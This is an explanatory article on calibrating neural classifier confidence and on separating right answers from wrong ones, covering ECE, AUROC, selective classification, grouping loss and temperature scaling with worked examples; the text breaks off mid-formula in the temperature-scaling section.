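# Calibrating neural classifier confidence and separating easy from hard inputs

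## What a classifier's confidence is asked to do

A neural classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal or tissue scans into healthy and diseased. With each answer it outputs its confidence, a number between 0 and 1. This number is useful because classifiers make mistakes and the people who run them often have an alternative. For example, a hospital can pass a doubtful scan to a doctor, and a self-driving car can give more weight to another sensor.

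People want a classifier's confidence to be calibrated and to separate right answers from wrong ones. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the network is right, so that about 80 of every 100 answers with a confidence of 0.80 are correct. Separation, which other authors call refinement, discrimination or ranking, means that confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones, so that someone who picks out the low-confidence answers finds the mistakes. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the corresponding task failure prediction, and in its ideal case every wrong answer has a lower confidence than every right one.

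A classifier's confidence can be well calibrated without separating easy inputs from hard ones, and it can separate them without being well calibrated. Much of the debate in this field is about whether methods that improve calibration also improve separation. Both properties matter even for in-distribution inputs, which come from the same source as the training data. A photograph of a bus raises a further problem for a network trained only on animals, because none of the network's classes is correct.

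### From logits to a confidence

The last layer of a classifier outputs one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials.

$$\sigma(\mathbf{z})_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $K$ is the number of classes. Suppose a network outputs the logits 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts cat, and its softmax confidence is the largest probability, 0.67. Many papers call this the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

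Softmax guarantees only that the probabilities are positive and add up to one, so the 0.67 need not match how often the answer is correct. Doubling every logit, to 4, 2 and 0, leaves the answer as cat but raises the confidence to 0.87. Temperature scaling, the best-known correction for a trained network, uses this effect by dividing all the logits by one fitted number. Training does push the probabilities towards their true values. The usual training loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. With unlimited data, this loss reaches its minimum only where the probabilities are the true ones, but real training sets are finite, so this guarantee does not apply to them.

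### Ten predictions, scored twice

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions and gets eight right. Two scorers, P and Q, each assign a confidence to every prediction. P gives all ten 0.80. Q gives the eight right predictions 0.99 and the two wrong ones 0.85.

Perfect calibration means that among all answers with confidence $p$, a share $p$ is right:

$$\Pr(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1]$$

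where $\hat{y}$ is the network's answer, $y$ the true label and $\hat{p}$ the confidence. A finite test set holds too few answers at any exact confidence to check this directly. The common workaround, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made their main yardstick, is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and compares accuracy with mean confidence in each bin $B_m$:

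$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

ECE is the average absolute gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. With ten bins of width 0.1, all of P's answers fall in one bin, where accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.80, so its ECE is 0. Q's answers fall in two bins. The eight right answers have a gap of 0.01 and the two wrong ones a gap of 0.85, so its ECE is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.178, a poor score.

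The usual measure of separation is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with a tie counting as half.

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-} \sum_{i \,\text{right}} \; \sum_{j \,\text{wrong}} \Bigl( \mathbf{1}[\hat{p}_i > \hat{p}_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[\hat{p}_i = \hat{p}_j] \Bigr)$$

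Here $n_+$ and $n_-$ count the right and wrong answers, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Eight right and two wrong answers make 16 pairs. P gives both answers in every pair the same confidence, so it scores 50%, which is chance, while Q always gives the right answer higher confidence and scores 100%.

Selective classification puts the ranking to work. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define a selective classifier as a pair: a classifier $h$ and a score $g$. If the score reaches a threshold $\tau$, the system gives its answer, and otherwise it abstains. Coverage is the share of inputs that it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

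$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{|\{i : g(x_i) \ge \tau\}|}{n}, \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{|\{i : g(x_i) \ge \tau,\; h(x_i) \ne y_i\}|}{|\{i : g(x_i) \ge \tau\}|}$$

With Q and a threshold of 0.9, coverage is 80% and selective risk is zero. P has no useful threshold, because at any threshold it answers either every input or none.

To judge a scorer over all thresholds at once, researchers average the selective risk over all coverages. This is the AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve. If $r_k$ is the error rate among the $k$ most confident answers, then

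$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k$$

For Q, the first eight terms are 0, the ninth is 1/9 and the tenth is 2/10, so their mean is 0.031. For P, the order is arbitrary. If ties are broken at random, the expected error rate is 0.20 at every coverage, so the expected AURC is also 0.20.

Q's ranking is perfect and its AURC is still not zero, because answering everything means including the two errors. How large this floor is depends on accuracy. In a large test set it equals $1 - a + a \ln a$ for a classifier with accuracy $a$, or 0.021 at 80% accuracy and 0.001 at 95%. (Q's 0.031 is a little higher than 0.021 only because ten predictions are so few.) A more accurate classifier can therefore have the lower AURC and the worse ranking. Excess AURC removes the floor. A perfect ranking would have a selective accuracy $\overline{\text{acc}}(c)$ of 1 up to coverage $a$, and of $a/c$ at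 any higher coverage $c$. Excess AURC adds up the shortfall from that curve:

$$\text{E-AURC} = \int_0^1 \bigl( \overline{\text{acc}}(c) - \text{acc}(c) \bigr)\, dc$$

where $\text{acc}(c)$ is the selective accuracy that the scorer really achieves. On ten predictions the integral becomes an average over $k$ as before, and it comes to 0 for Q and 0.169 for P. AUROC also ignores the floor, but Rabanser and Papernot point out that AUROC and the area under the accuracy–coverage curve do not always put methods in the same order, so a method can win on one and lose on the other.

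Suppose the user can send two of the ten cases to a human who always gets them right. With Q, the user would send the two at 0.85. Both of those answers were wrong, so the remaining eight are all correct. With P, every case has the same confidence, so the user may as well choose at random. On average, that catches 0.4 errors and leaves 1.6 among the remaining eight answers, the same 20% error rate as before. The chance of catching both errors is 1 in 45.

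P is still useful because its numbers let the user estimate, before anyone has checked a label, that about two answers in ten will be wrong. Q's numbers imply only 0.38 errors in ten. The difference matters whenever a decision depends on the size of the number instead of its rank. Suppose a review costs 1 and an uncaught error costs 6, so that a review is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above one in six. A user who takes P at face value sees a 20% chance everywhere and reviews all ten cases, at a total cost of 10. A user who takes Q at face value sees chances of 1% and 15% and reviews nothing, and the two errors cost 12. If that user had treated Q purely as a ranking and reviewed the bottom two cases, they would have caught both errors at a total cost of 2.

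### Two ways for an input to be hard

An input is hard, for a particular classifier, when that classifier is likely to get it wrong. Rabanser and Papernot write this as the correctness posterior, the probability that the classifier's answer to an input $x$ is the true label:

$$\eta_h(x) = \Pr\bigl( h(x) = Y \mid X = x \bigr)$$

Inputs are easy when $\eta_h(x)$ is high and hard when it is low. An ideal ranking would sort inputs by $\eta_h(x)$, but this value can be low for two unrelated reasons.

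If 60% of the people who handwrite a certain sloppy digit mean a 4 and 40% mean a 9, the label is ambiguous, and no classifier can be right more than 60% of the time on that shape. Every human reader would recognize a clear 7 with a bar through its stem, but a network might classify it as a 2 if that style hardly appears in the training set. In that case the network has learned this region badly, and since it gives the same wrong answer each time, $\eta_h(x)$ is 0.

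The ideal confidence for the sloppy digit is 0.60, and a network can in principle learn that value from enough examples with mixed labels. The ideal confidence for the barred 7 is 0, which softmax confidence cannot reach because the largest of $K$ probabilities is always at least $1/K$. The network also computes this confidence with the same weights that produced the mistake. Rabanser and Papernot recommend different remedies for the two problems: additional or repeated labels for label noise, and a more capable model (or training on the outputs of one) for the errors of a model that is too weak.

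Most test sets record one label per input, so an answer of 4 for the sloppy digit counts as either entirely right or entirely wrong. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) argues that this convention limits calibration more than the choice of correction method does when human annotators disagree.

### Known faults of ECE

ECE is the standard measure of calibration, but it has several faults. P got a perfect ECE of zero despite having no ability to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. ECE also uses absolute values, which discard the direction of the error. An ECE of 0.09 can mean too much confidence or too little, and finding out which requires a reliability diagram (a plot of accuracy against confidence, bin by bin) or the signed gap.

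The number of bins causes a subtler problem. Q's ECE was 0.178 with ten bins. With five, the confidences 0.85 and 0.99 fall into the same bin, where the accuracy is 0.80 and the mean confidence is 0.962. The ECE drops to 0.162 because the slight underconfidence on the right answers cancels a little of the overconfidence on the wrong ones. Too many bins can raise the ECE instead. If P's ten confidences differed very slightly and each had its own bin, every bin would have an accuracy of 1 or 0, the gaps would be about 0.2 or 0.8, and the ECE would rise to 0.32, even though P would be as well calibrated as before.

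Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, treat these as two biases of the estimate. Binning always pulls it down, and sampling noise inside the bins always pushes it up. For a version of ECE that squares the gaps, they work out the upward push in a bin with $n_i$ predictions as

$$\frac{1}{n_i}\bigl( \mathbb{V}[A] + \mathbb{V}[C] - 2\,\text{Cov}[C, A] \bigr)$$

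where $A$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $C$ is the confidence, $\mathbb{V}$ is the variance and Cov the covariance. The variance of $A$ is greatest when accuracy is near 50%, so the bias is larger for weak networks than for strong ones. This is not a small technicality. In one family of networks that they tested on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, ECE either rose or fell with classification error depending on how many bins went into the estimate.

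There is no agreed number of bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions in each, and *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports results for 20 bins of each kind. Small differences between ECEs from different papers therefore mean very little. The negative log-likelihood and the Brier score (the mean squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes) need no bins, but both also depend on accuracy. Minderer and colleagues found that both correlate strongly with classification error, but after they removed that correlation, the model families compared much as they had under ECE.

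### Are neural networks overconfident?

For several years the standard view was that modern neural networks are overconfident, which goes back to a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues. Work from 2005 had found neural networks well calibrated on two-class problems, and Guo and colleagues expected a similar result. They compared a five-layer LeNet, a 1990s design, with a 110-layer ResNet, a 2016 design, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet had a much lower error rate than the LeNet (27.83% against 44.92%) but a higher expected calibration error, or ECE (16.53% against 4.85%). The reliability diagram showed that the ResNet was overconfident, with average confidence well above its accuracy, while the LeNet's confidence was close to its accuracy. Most of the other networks and datasets they tried, including text, had an ECE between 4% and 10%.

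They then looked for the cause by varying one factor at a time. Making a ResNet deeper or wider raised its ECE. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, made a six-layer convolutional network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Calibration kept improving as they increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights, well past the point of best accuracy. They wrote that they "cannot claim causality" for any of these effects.

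They attribute the overconfidence to the training loss. Once a large network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can still lower its loss by raising its confidence. Moving the correct class from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss on that example from 0.105 to 0.010. On a test input that the network gets wrong, higher confidence increases the loss. If the probability of the correct class drops from 0.10 to 0.01, the loss doubles from 2.3 to 4.6. The ResNet's training curves are consistent with this explanation. Late in training, the loss on test images rose even though the test error fell from 29% to 27%, which suggests that the network's probabilities were getting worse while its accuracy improved.

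Four years later, Minderer and colleagues at Google measured the calibration of 180 image models from 16 families. Several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the older networks, notably the Vision Transformer (ViT), which borrows its architecture from language models, and MLP-Mixer. Neither uses convolutions. Most models were still slightly overconfident on ordinary ImageNet images, and larger models within a family tended to be slightly worse calibrated. The amount of pretraining data hardly mattered. For one ResNet, ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185 with either 1.3 million or 300 million pretraining images. They suspected that architecture explained the differences between families. One family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was strongly underconfident, and it was also the only one trained with label smoothing, which takes some probability from the correct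 class in the training targets and spreads it over all the classes.

By 2025, underconfidence no longer looked unusual. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three newer image models (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older ones on ImageNet and found that all three newer models were underconfident. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the images correctly with an ECE of 0.094, while a ViT classified 81.8% correctly with an ECE of 0.038. As in 2017, the more accurate network was worse calibrated, but this time it was underconfident rather than overconfident. Six models are too few to establish why, and the researchers do not claim to know whether architecture, pretraining or the training recipe is responsible. The pattern did not hold when they retrained the networks on four sets of medical images, where the two convolutional networks, including ConvNeXt, had the lowest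 calibration errors.

Two medical papers from 2026 suggest that architecture alone is a poor explanation for miscalibration. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), a ViT and a ResNet-50 that classify brain scans are both mildly underconfident, with an ECE of about 0.07 and a fitted temperature of 0.62. (A temperature below 1 means that the correction raised the confidence.) *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026) reports still lower temperatures for three networks on cervical cell images, about 0.25 for two transformers and 0.40 for a DenseNet. The search allowed nothing below 0.25, so the best temperature for the transformers may be lower, and the sets of images used for fitting were small. Guo and colleagues found overconfidence in ResNets and DenseNets, so the same kind of network can evidently err in either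 direction, depending on the data and the training.

Training targets are one likely reason. *UniJev* (2026) reports on nine-billion-parameter models that handle three kinds of input, including images and text. Fine-tuning on hard labels, which put all the probability on one class, left the models overconfident on every kind of input. Fine-tuning on soft labels, which spread the probability across classes, left them underconfident, although according to the paper the comparison does not isolate the effect of softening. One soft-label model was slightly underconfident on average, with an accuracy of 0.792 and a mean confidence of 0.753, but it was overconfident on some text inputs. About half of its image answers had confidences between 0.90 and 0.95, and nearly all of those were right, but only 70% of its few text answers with confidences above 0.95 were right.

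For large language models, researchers often measure the confidence a model writes in its reply rather than a softmax confidence, and the results are just as mixed. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found overconfidence on logical reasoning questions and underconfidence on easy science questions, with stated confidence changing too little as difficulty changed. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that general-purpose models were overconfident in every condition on medical questions about images, and that larger models were no better. The newest models may be different. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that mean stated confidence was up to 29 percentage points above accuracy for models tested in June 2026, but the gap was 0.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July.

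## Why good calibration does not imply good separation

Scorer P was calibrated but did not separate right answers from wrong ones, while scorer Q separated them but was not calibrated. Some measures penalise both failures, and splitting such a measure into parts shows which part a calibration method can repair and which it does not change.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule takes a stated probability and the actual outcome and returns a loss. It is strictly proper if stating the true probability is the only way to minimize the expected loss. The negative log-likelihood and the Brier score are both strictly proper.

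For the Brier score, this takes one line of algebra. Suppose an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and the stated confidence is $s$. The loss is $(s-1)^2$ if the answer is right and $s^2$ if it is wrong, so the expected loss is

$$q(s-1)^2 + (1-q)s^2 = (s-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term does not depend on $s$, and the first is zero only when $s = q$. If the true chance is 0.7, the average loss is 0.21 for a stated confidence of 0.7 and 0.25 for a stated confidence of 0.9.

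ECE is not strictly proper, because a classifier can also bring it to zero by giving the overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as P did. *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and Its Impact on Refinement* (Singh, Bay and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a way to cheat, known as predicting the marginal.

### Calibration loss, grouping loss and irreducible loss

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, build on a decomposition by Meelis Kull and Peter Flach that splits the expected loss of any strictly proper score into three parts. Let $Z$ be 1 when the classifier's answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let $\hat{p}$ be the confidence. Let $c$ be the accuracy among all inputs that get the same confidence, and let $\eta_h$ be the correctness posterior, the chance that the answer to this particular input is right. For the Brier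 score,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat{p} - Z)^2\bigr] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat{p} - c)^2\bigr]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(c - \eta_h)^2\bigr]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\eta_h(1 - \eta_h)\bigr]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

The cross terms vanish because $c$ is the average of $\eta_h$ over inputs with the same confidence, and $\eta_h$ is the average of $Z$ at a single input. The negative log-likelihood splits the same way, with Kullback–Leibler divergences (which measure how far one probability distribution is from another) replacing the squared distances.

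Calibration loss is the squared counterpart of ECE. Irreducible loss comes from inputs where the correctness of the answer is a matter of chance, such as the sloppy digit that 60% of writers intend as a 4. This loss is irreducible only for a fixed classifier, since a different classifier would give different answers and so have a different $\eta_h$.

Grouping loss arises when inputs of different true difficulty receive the same confidence. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give the example of a calibrated cancer-risk classifier that assigns a risk of 0.6 to a group of people, 60% of whom have cancer. Everyone in one half of the group could have cancer, compared with only 20% of the other half. The 0.6 would then be correct for the group as a whole, so it would add no calibration loss, but it would be 40 percentage points off for every person, giving an average grouping loss of 0.4² = 0.16.

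A classifier can be both well calibrated and accurate and still fail to separate easy inputs from hard ones. Suppose a two-class classifier gives a confidence of 0.7 to two equally large groups of inputs, and its answers are right 55% of the time in the first group and 85% in the second. It is calibrated at 0.7, and its answers are the best available for both groups, but 0.7 is too high for every input in the first group and too low for every input in the second. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that a two-class classifier can be perfectly calibrated and have the best possible accuracy while nearly all of its confidences are wrong.

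### What recalibration can recover

Nobody can observe $\eta_h$ for a single input with a single label. An older form of the decomposition avoids it by merging grouping loss and irreducible loss into one quantity, uncertainty minus resolution:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{calibration loss} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(c - a)^2\bigr]}_{\text{resolution}}$$

where $a$ is the overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends on accuracy alone. Resolution is high when answers with different confidences differ a lot in how often they are right.

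P and Q score the same ten answers, eight of them right, so their uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. P gives every answer a confidence of 0.8, which equals the overall accuracy, so its calibration loss is zero. Its resolution is also zero because it has only one confidence level. Q's calibration loss is 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.85² = 0.1446, nearly all of it from the two wrong answers at 0.85. Its resolution is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, the highest possible at this accuracy.

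| Scorer | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| P, recalibrated | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Q | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.1446 | 0.1446 |
| Q, recalibrated | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

Recalibration replaces each stated confidence with the accuracy observed at that confidence. For Q, it changes 0.99 to 1 and 0.85 to 0, which reduces the Brier score to zero. (In practice, the replacement values come from separate data, so the result is less exact.) For P, it leaves 0.80 unchanged, so the score doesn't improve. Even before recalibration, the badly calibrated Q had a slightly better Brier score than the perfectly calibrated P.

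All of P's 0.16 is grouping loss if Q would keep identifying the errors on new inputs, because it is then possible to predict which answers are right. If Q identified the errors by chance and every answer had an 80% chance of being right, all of the 0.16 is irreducible loss. Ten answers are too few to tell these cases apart.

Recalibration can also make things worse. When a method maps the old confidence to a new one, Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that

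$$\text{GL}_{\text{new}} = \text{GL}_{\text{old}} + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbb{V}[\,c \mid \hat{p}_{\text{new}}\,]\bigr]$$

where GL is grouping loss and $c$ is still the accuracy at the old confidence. The added term is never negative. It is zero if the map is one-to-one, and it is positive if the map merges confidences at which accuracy differed. So no function of the confidence alone can reduce grouping loss. Suppose someone "recalibrates" Q by replacing both of its confidences with 0.80. ECE falls from 0.178 to zero, which looks like complete success, but the Brier score rises from 0.1446 to 0.16 and AUROC falls from 100% to 50%. The result is P.

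Resolution is not quite the same as AUROC, because it doesn't depend on whether right answers get higher or lower confidence than wrong ones. If Q had given 0.85 to the right answers and 0.99 to the wrong ones, its resolution would still be 0.16 but its AUROC would be 0%. A recalibration that preserves the order of the confidences would leave the AUROC at 0%, so fixing it requires a recalibration that can reverse the order.

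### Why calibration methods lower confidence

If recalibration can leave the ranking alone, why do calibration methods have a reputation for damaging it? Singh and colleagues start from the definition of ECE. Suppose the network is overconfident in every bin, so that mean confidence is at least as high as accuracy in each of them. The absolute value signs then have no effect, and the sum over bins collapses:

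$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr) = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

Methods that improve the calibration of an overconfident network lower its confidence overall, mainly because lowering mean confidence is the only way to reduce ECE when accuracy is fixed.

With five bins, Q's ECE is 0.162, which is exactly its mean confidence minus its accuracy. With ten bins, its ECE is higher, at 0.178, because one bin is slightly underconfident. For real networks, mean confidence is at or above accuracy in most bins. Singh and colleagues used 100 bins and found this in 80 of them for ImageNet, 95 for CIFAR-100, 94 for STL-10 and 86 for CUB-200 (the last two are smaller sets of photographs).

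The argument does not need the condition to hold everywhere. Gaps between confidence and accuracy in opposite directions cancel in the overall mean but not in ECE, so ECE is at least the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy. A network with a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.80 has an ECE of at least 0.15, however its predictions are binned. For it to become well calibrated, its mean confidence must fall or its accuracy must rise. For underconfident networks, such as the newer image models that Hekler and colleagues measured, calibration requires higher confidence instead.

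None of this determines which answers lose confidence. Lowering every confidence while keeping the order the same does not change AUROC. Ideally a method would lower the confidence of only the wrong answers, but it would need to know which ones they are. Separation gets worse when the confidence of right answers drops so far that they mix with the wrong ones. Singh and colleagues argue that penalties applied during training tend to cause this because they pull all confidences towards the same point. In one of their examples, label smoothing cut ECE from 4.80% to 3.93% while AUROC fell from 90% to 78%. Zhu and colleagues likewise conclude from their experiments that calibration methods often just align average confidence with accuracy and leave right and wrong answers worse separated. These findings are about particular methods and do not follow from the identity alone.

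### A faulty link between ECE and AUROC

Singh and colleagues go one step further and rewrite the identity in terms of AUROC. They take a published formula for average accuracy,

$$\mathbb{E}[A] = \pi(1-\pi)(2r - 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of answers that are right and $r$ is the AUROC, and substitute it for the accuracy in the identity. The result is an expression in which ECE falls as AUROC rises. From this they conclude that a method can improve calibration either by lowering confidence or by improving separation, and they offer it as an explanation for earlier findings that training a network to rank its answers better also improved its calibration.

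But the formula and the identity use different accuracies. The formula uses the accuracy of a detector that looks only at the confidence and guesses "right" for every answer above a threshold and "wrong" for every answer below it. This accuracy is averaged as the threshold moves through the ranked answers. (Singh and colleagues describe this as an average over true-positive rates, but the formula matches an average over the share of answers above the threshold.) The identity uses the classifier's own accuracy, which does not depend on the confidences.

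The classifier behind P and Q has an accuracy of 0.80 in both cases, but the formula gives 0.50 for P and 0.66 for Q. Using these values in the identity yields an ECE of 0.30 for P, whose true ECE is zero, and 0.302 for Q, whose true ECE with five bins is 0.162.

An example with invented numbers shows that the link itself fails, quite apart from the sizes. Of 100 answers, 80 are right. Fifty of the 100 have a confidence of 0.96, and the other 50 have a confidence of 0.88. If 4 of the 20 wrong answers have the higher confidence and 16 have the lower, both bins are overconfident, with accuracies of 0.92 and 0.68, and the AUROC is 68.8%. If the same confidences are shuffled among the inputs so that 13 wrong answers have the higher confidence and 7 have the lower, both bins are still overconfident, with accuracies of 0.74 and 0.86, but the AUROC drops to 40.6%, worse than chance. The ECE is 0.12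 in both arrangements because the mean confidence and overall accuracy are the same. According to the rewritten formula, it should have risen by 0.09.

So only the first half of the derivation holds. Better ranking may well go along with better calibration in practice, as the earlier experiments found, but this algebra cannot explain why.

### Measuring grouping loss

Calibration loss is fairly easy to estimate because it needs only the accuracy at each confidence. Grouping loss depends on $\eta_h$, which is unknown, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues found a way to estimate a lower bound. They divide the inputs in each confidence bin into regions according to the activations in the network's penultimate layer, the last stage before the logits. If accuracy differs between regions, inputs with the same confidence must differ in difficulty. For example, if answers with a confidence of 0.7 are right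 60% of the time in one half of the bin and 80% in the other, the grouping loss in that bin is at least 0.1² = 0.01. The estimate is only a lower bound because it misses differences within a region.

The researchers choose the regions by fitting a decision tree to separate right answers from wrong ones on one half of the data. They then measure each region's accuracy on the other half, so that splits that only fit noise do not inflate the estimate. They also subtract two other sources of error. The first is sampling noise, which makes regions with the same accuracy look different. In a region of 30 images with a true accuracy of 0.7, noise alone would add about 0.007. The second is binning, which groups slightly different confidences at which accuracy may differ. In simulations where the researchers knew the true grouping loss, the corrected estimate came close to it from below, provided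 the regions were fine enough, while the uncorrected estimate was much too high.

They applied this to image classifiers trained on ImageNet, with 15 confidence bins and at most one region for every 30 images. Their test sets included the ordinary ImageNet validation set and ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of the same classes as paintings, toys, tattoos, origami and other renditions that the networks had not been trained to recognise. The table gives their estimates for four of the networks. Recalibration here means isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve from confidence to accuracy.

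| Network | Ordinary images: calibration loss | Ordinary images: grouping loss | Renditions: calibration loss | Renditions: grouping loss | Renditions: grouping loss after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Large | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.029 | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| ViT L-16 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.096 | 0.044 | 0.043 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.004 | −0.001 | 0.082 | 0.020 | 0.018 |

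On the renditions, recalibration removed practically all the calibration loss and left the grouping loss about the same, as the theory predicts. The square root of 0.055 is 0.23, so even a perfectly recalibrated ConvNeXt Large would have a typical error of at least 23 points in its confidence on a single image. Both losses also differ between networks of similar accuracy. Before recalibration, ConvNeXt Tiny had a lower calibration loss on the renditions than a smaller ViT, the B-16 (0.017 against 0.044). But its grouping loss, which remains after recalibration, was nearly twice as high (0.036 against 0.019).

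On the validation set of ordinary images, however, none of the 27 networks had an estimated grouping loss above 0.003, and many of the estimates were slightly negative, which can only be noise. A version of the language model BART that sorts questions by topic showed the same contrast. Its estimated grouping loss was zero on the five topics it had been trained on and 0.015 on five new ones. Perez-Lebel and colleagues conclude that grouping loss is larger outside the training distribution.

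A lower bound near zero does not prove that confidence is nearly ideal on ordinary inputs, because the grouping loss may still be large in ways the tree failed to find. The tree can also only split inputs by their features in the network's penultimate layer. If a network represents a barred 7 exactly as it represents a 2, no partition of that layer can separate the two, even though one answer is wrong and the other right. The experiment does rule out a large, simple pattern of over- and underconfidence in those features on ordinary images.

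### Miscalibration that cancels out between kinds of input

ECE groups answers by confidence. Yang, Zhan and Gan argue in *Beyond Probability Partitions* that measures of calibration error differ mainly in how they group the data. If a network is overconfident on one kind of input and underconfident on another, grouping by confidence can mix the two and hide both errors.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, look for such regions without deciding in advance what they might be. They define the miscalibration field as the gap between the true probability and the stated one at each input:

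$$\delta(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y - f(X) \mid X = x]$$

Here $f$ is the stated probability, and $Y$ is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. A negative $\delta(x)$ means overconfidence and a positive one means underconfidence. When the event is that the classifier's answer is right, the average of $\delta(x)^2$ is exactly calibration loss plus grouping loss, the two parts of the Brier score that come from bad confidences.

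To estimate the field, the method trains a small network that maps inputs to a new space, then averages $Y - f$ over each input's neighbours there. Training favours arrangements in which these local averages are far from zero, because the errors of overconfident and underconfident inputs would cancel if they were grouped together. Without a penalty on very small neighbourhoods, the network could isolate every input, and each average would be a single noisy outcome. In a test on 10,000 artificial points in three clusters, one overconfident, one underconfident and one well calibrated, the overall reliability diagram looked nearly perfect, but the method's estimate had a correlation of 0.95 with the true field.

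They then applied the method to 12 large language models on four benchmarks, 48 combinations in all. For each, they compared the calibration error over all the test data with the error in the worse of two regions, one that the method had marked as overconfident and one as underconfident. The difference was at least 0.06 in 18 of the 48 combinations, where the worse region contained 41% of the test examples on average. So hidden miscalibration can affect a large part of the data where it occurs, although most combinations fell below that threshold. Choosing the worse of two regions also increases the difference a little by chance.

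Their main worked example uses a dataset of paired replies in which human annotators marked the one they preferred, and $f$ is the model's probability that the annotators preferred the first reply. In this example, "overconfident" means leaning too far towards the first reply, not being too sure of whichever reply the model picks.

As the decomposition suggests, corrections based on confidence alone had mixed results. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression reduced the overall calibration error, but they were less consistent in the miscalibrated regions and often worsened calibration on data that had been well calibrated. Adjusting confidence by the estimated local error helped in both overconfident and underconfident regions, especially where the local error varied most. This method needs labelled examples from the same kind of data, and it does not show why a region is miscalibrated.

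*Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (2026) uses newer lower-bound estimators and reports substantial grouping loss when language models answer questions. The loss was smaller in larger models and greater after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, who studied only models without such tuning, found that in several model families, miscalibration varied more across inputs as models grew. These findings may not conflict, because grouping loss counts only differences between inputs with the same confidence, while Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's measure also includes differences between confidence levels, which recalibration could remove.

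## Temperature scaling and other adjustments after training

A post-hoc method adjusts the confidences of a trained network without changing its weights. Guo and colleagues proposed the best-known one, temperature scaling, in their 2017 paper on overconfidence. It preserves the ranking of answers by confidence exactly when there are two classes, but only roughly when there are more. Researchers often treat it as if it always corrected calibration without affecting that ranking.

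### Fitting the temperature

The method needs labelled examples that the network did not train on. On its training examples a large network is nearly always right, so very high confidence looks justified there. For CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues set aside 5,000 of the 50,000 training images. The user runs the trained network on these held-out examples, stores the logits, and divides all of them by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

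$$p_k^{(T)}(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)/T}}$$

The fitted temperature is the one with the lowest negative log-likelihood on the $n$ held-out examples:

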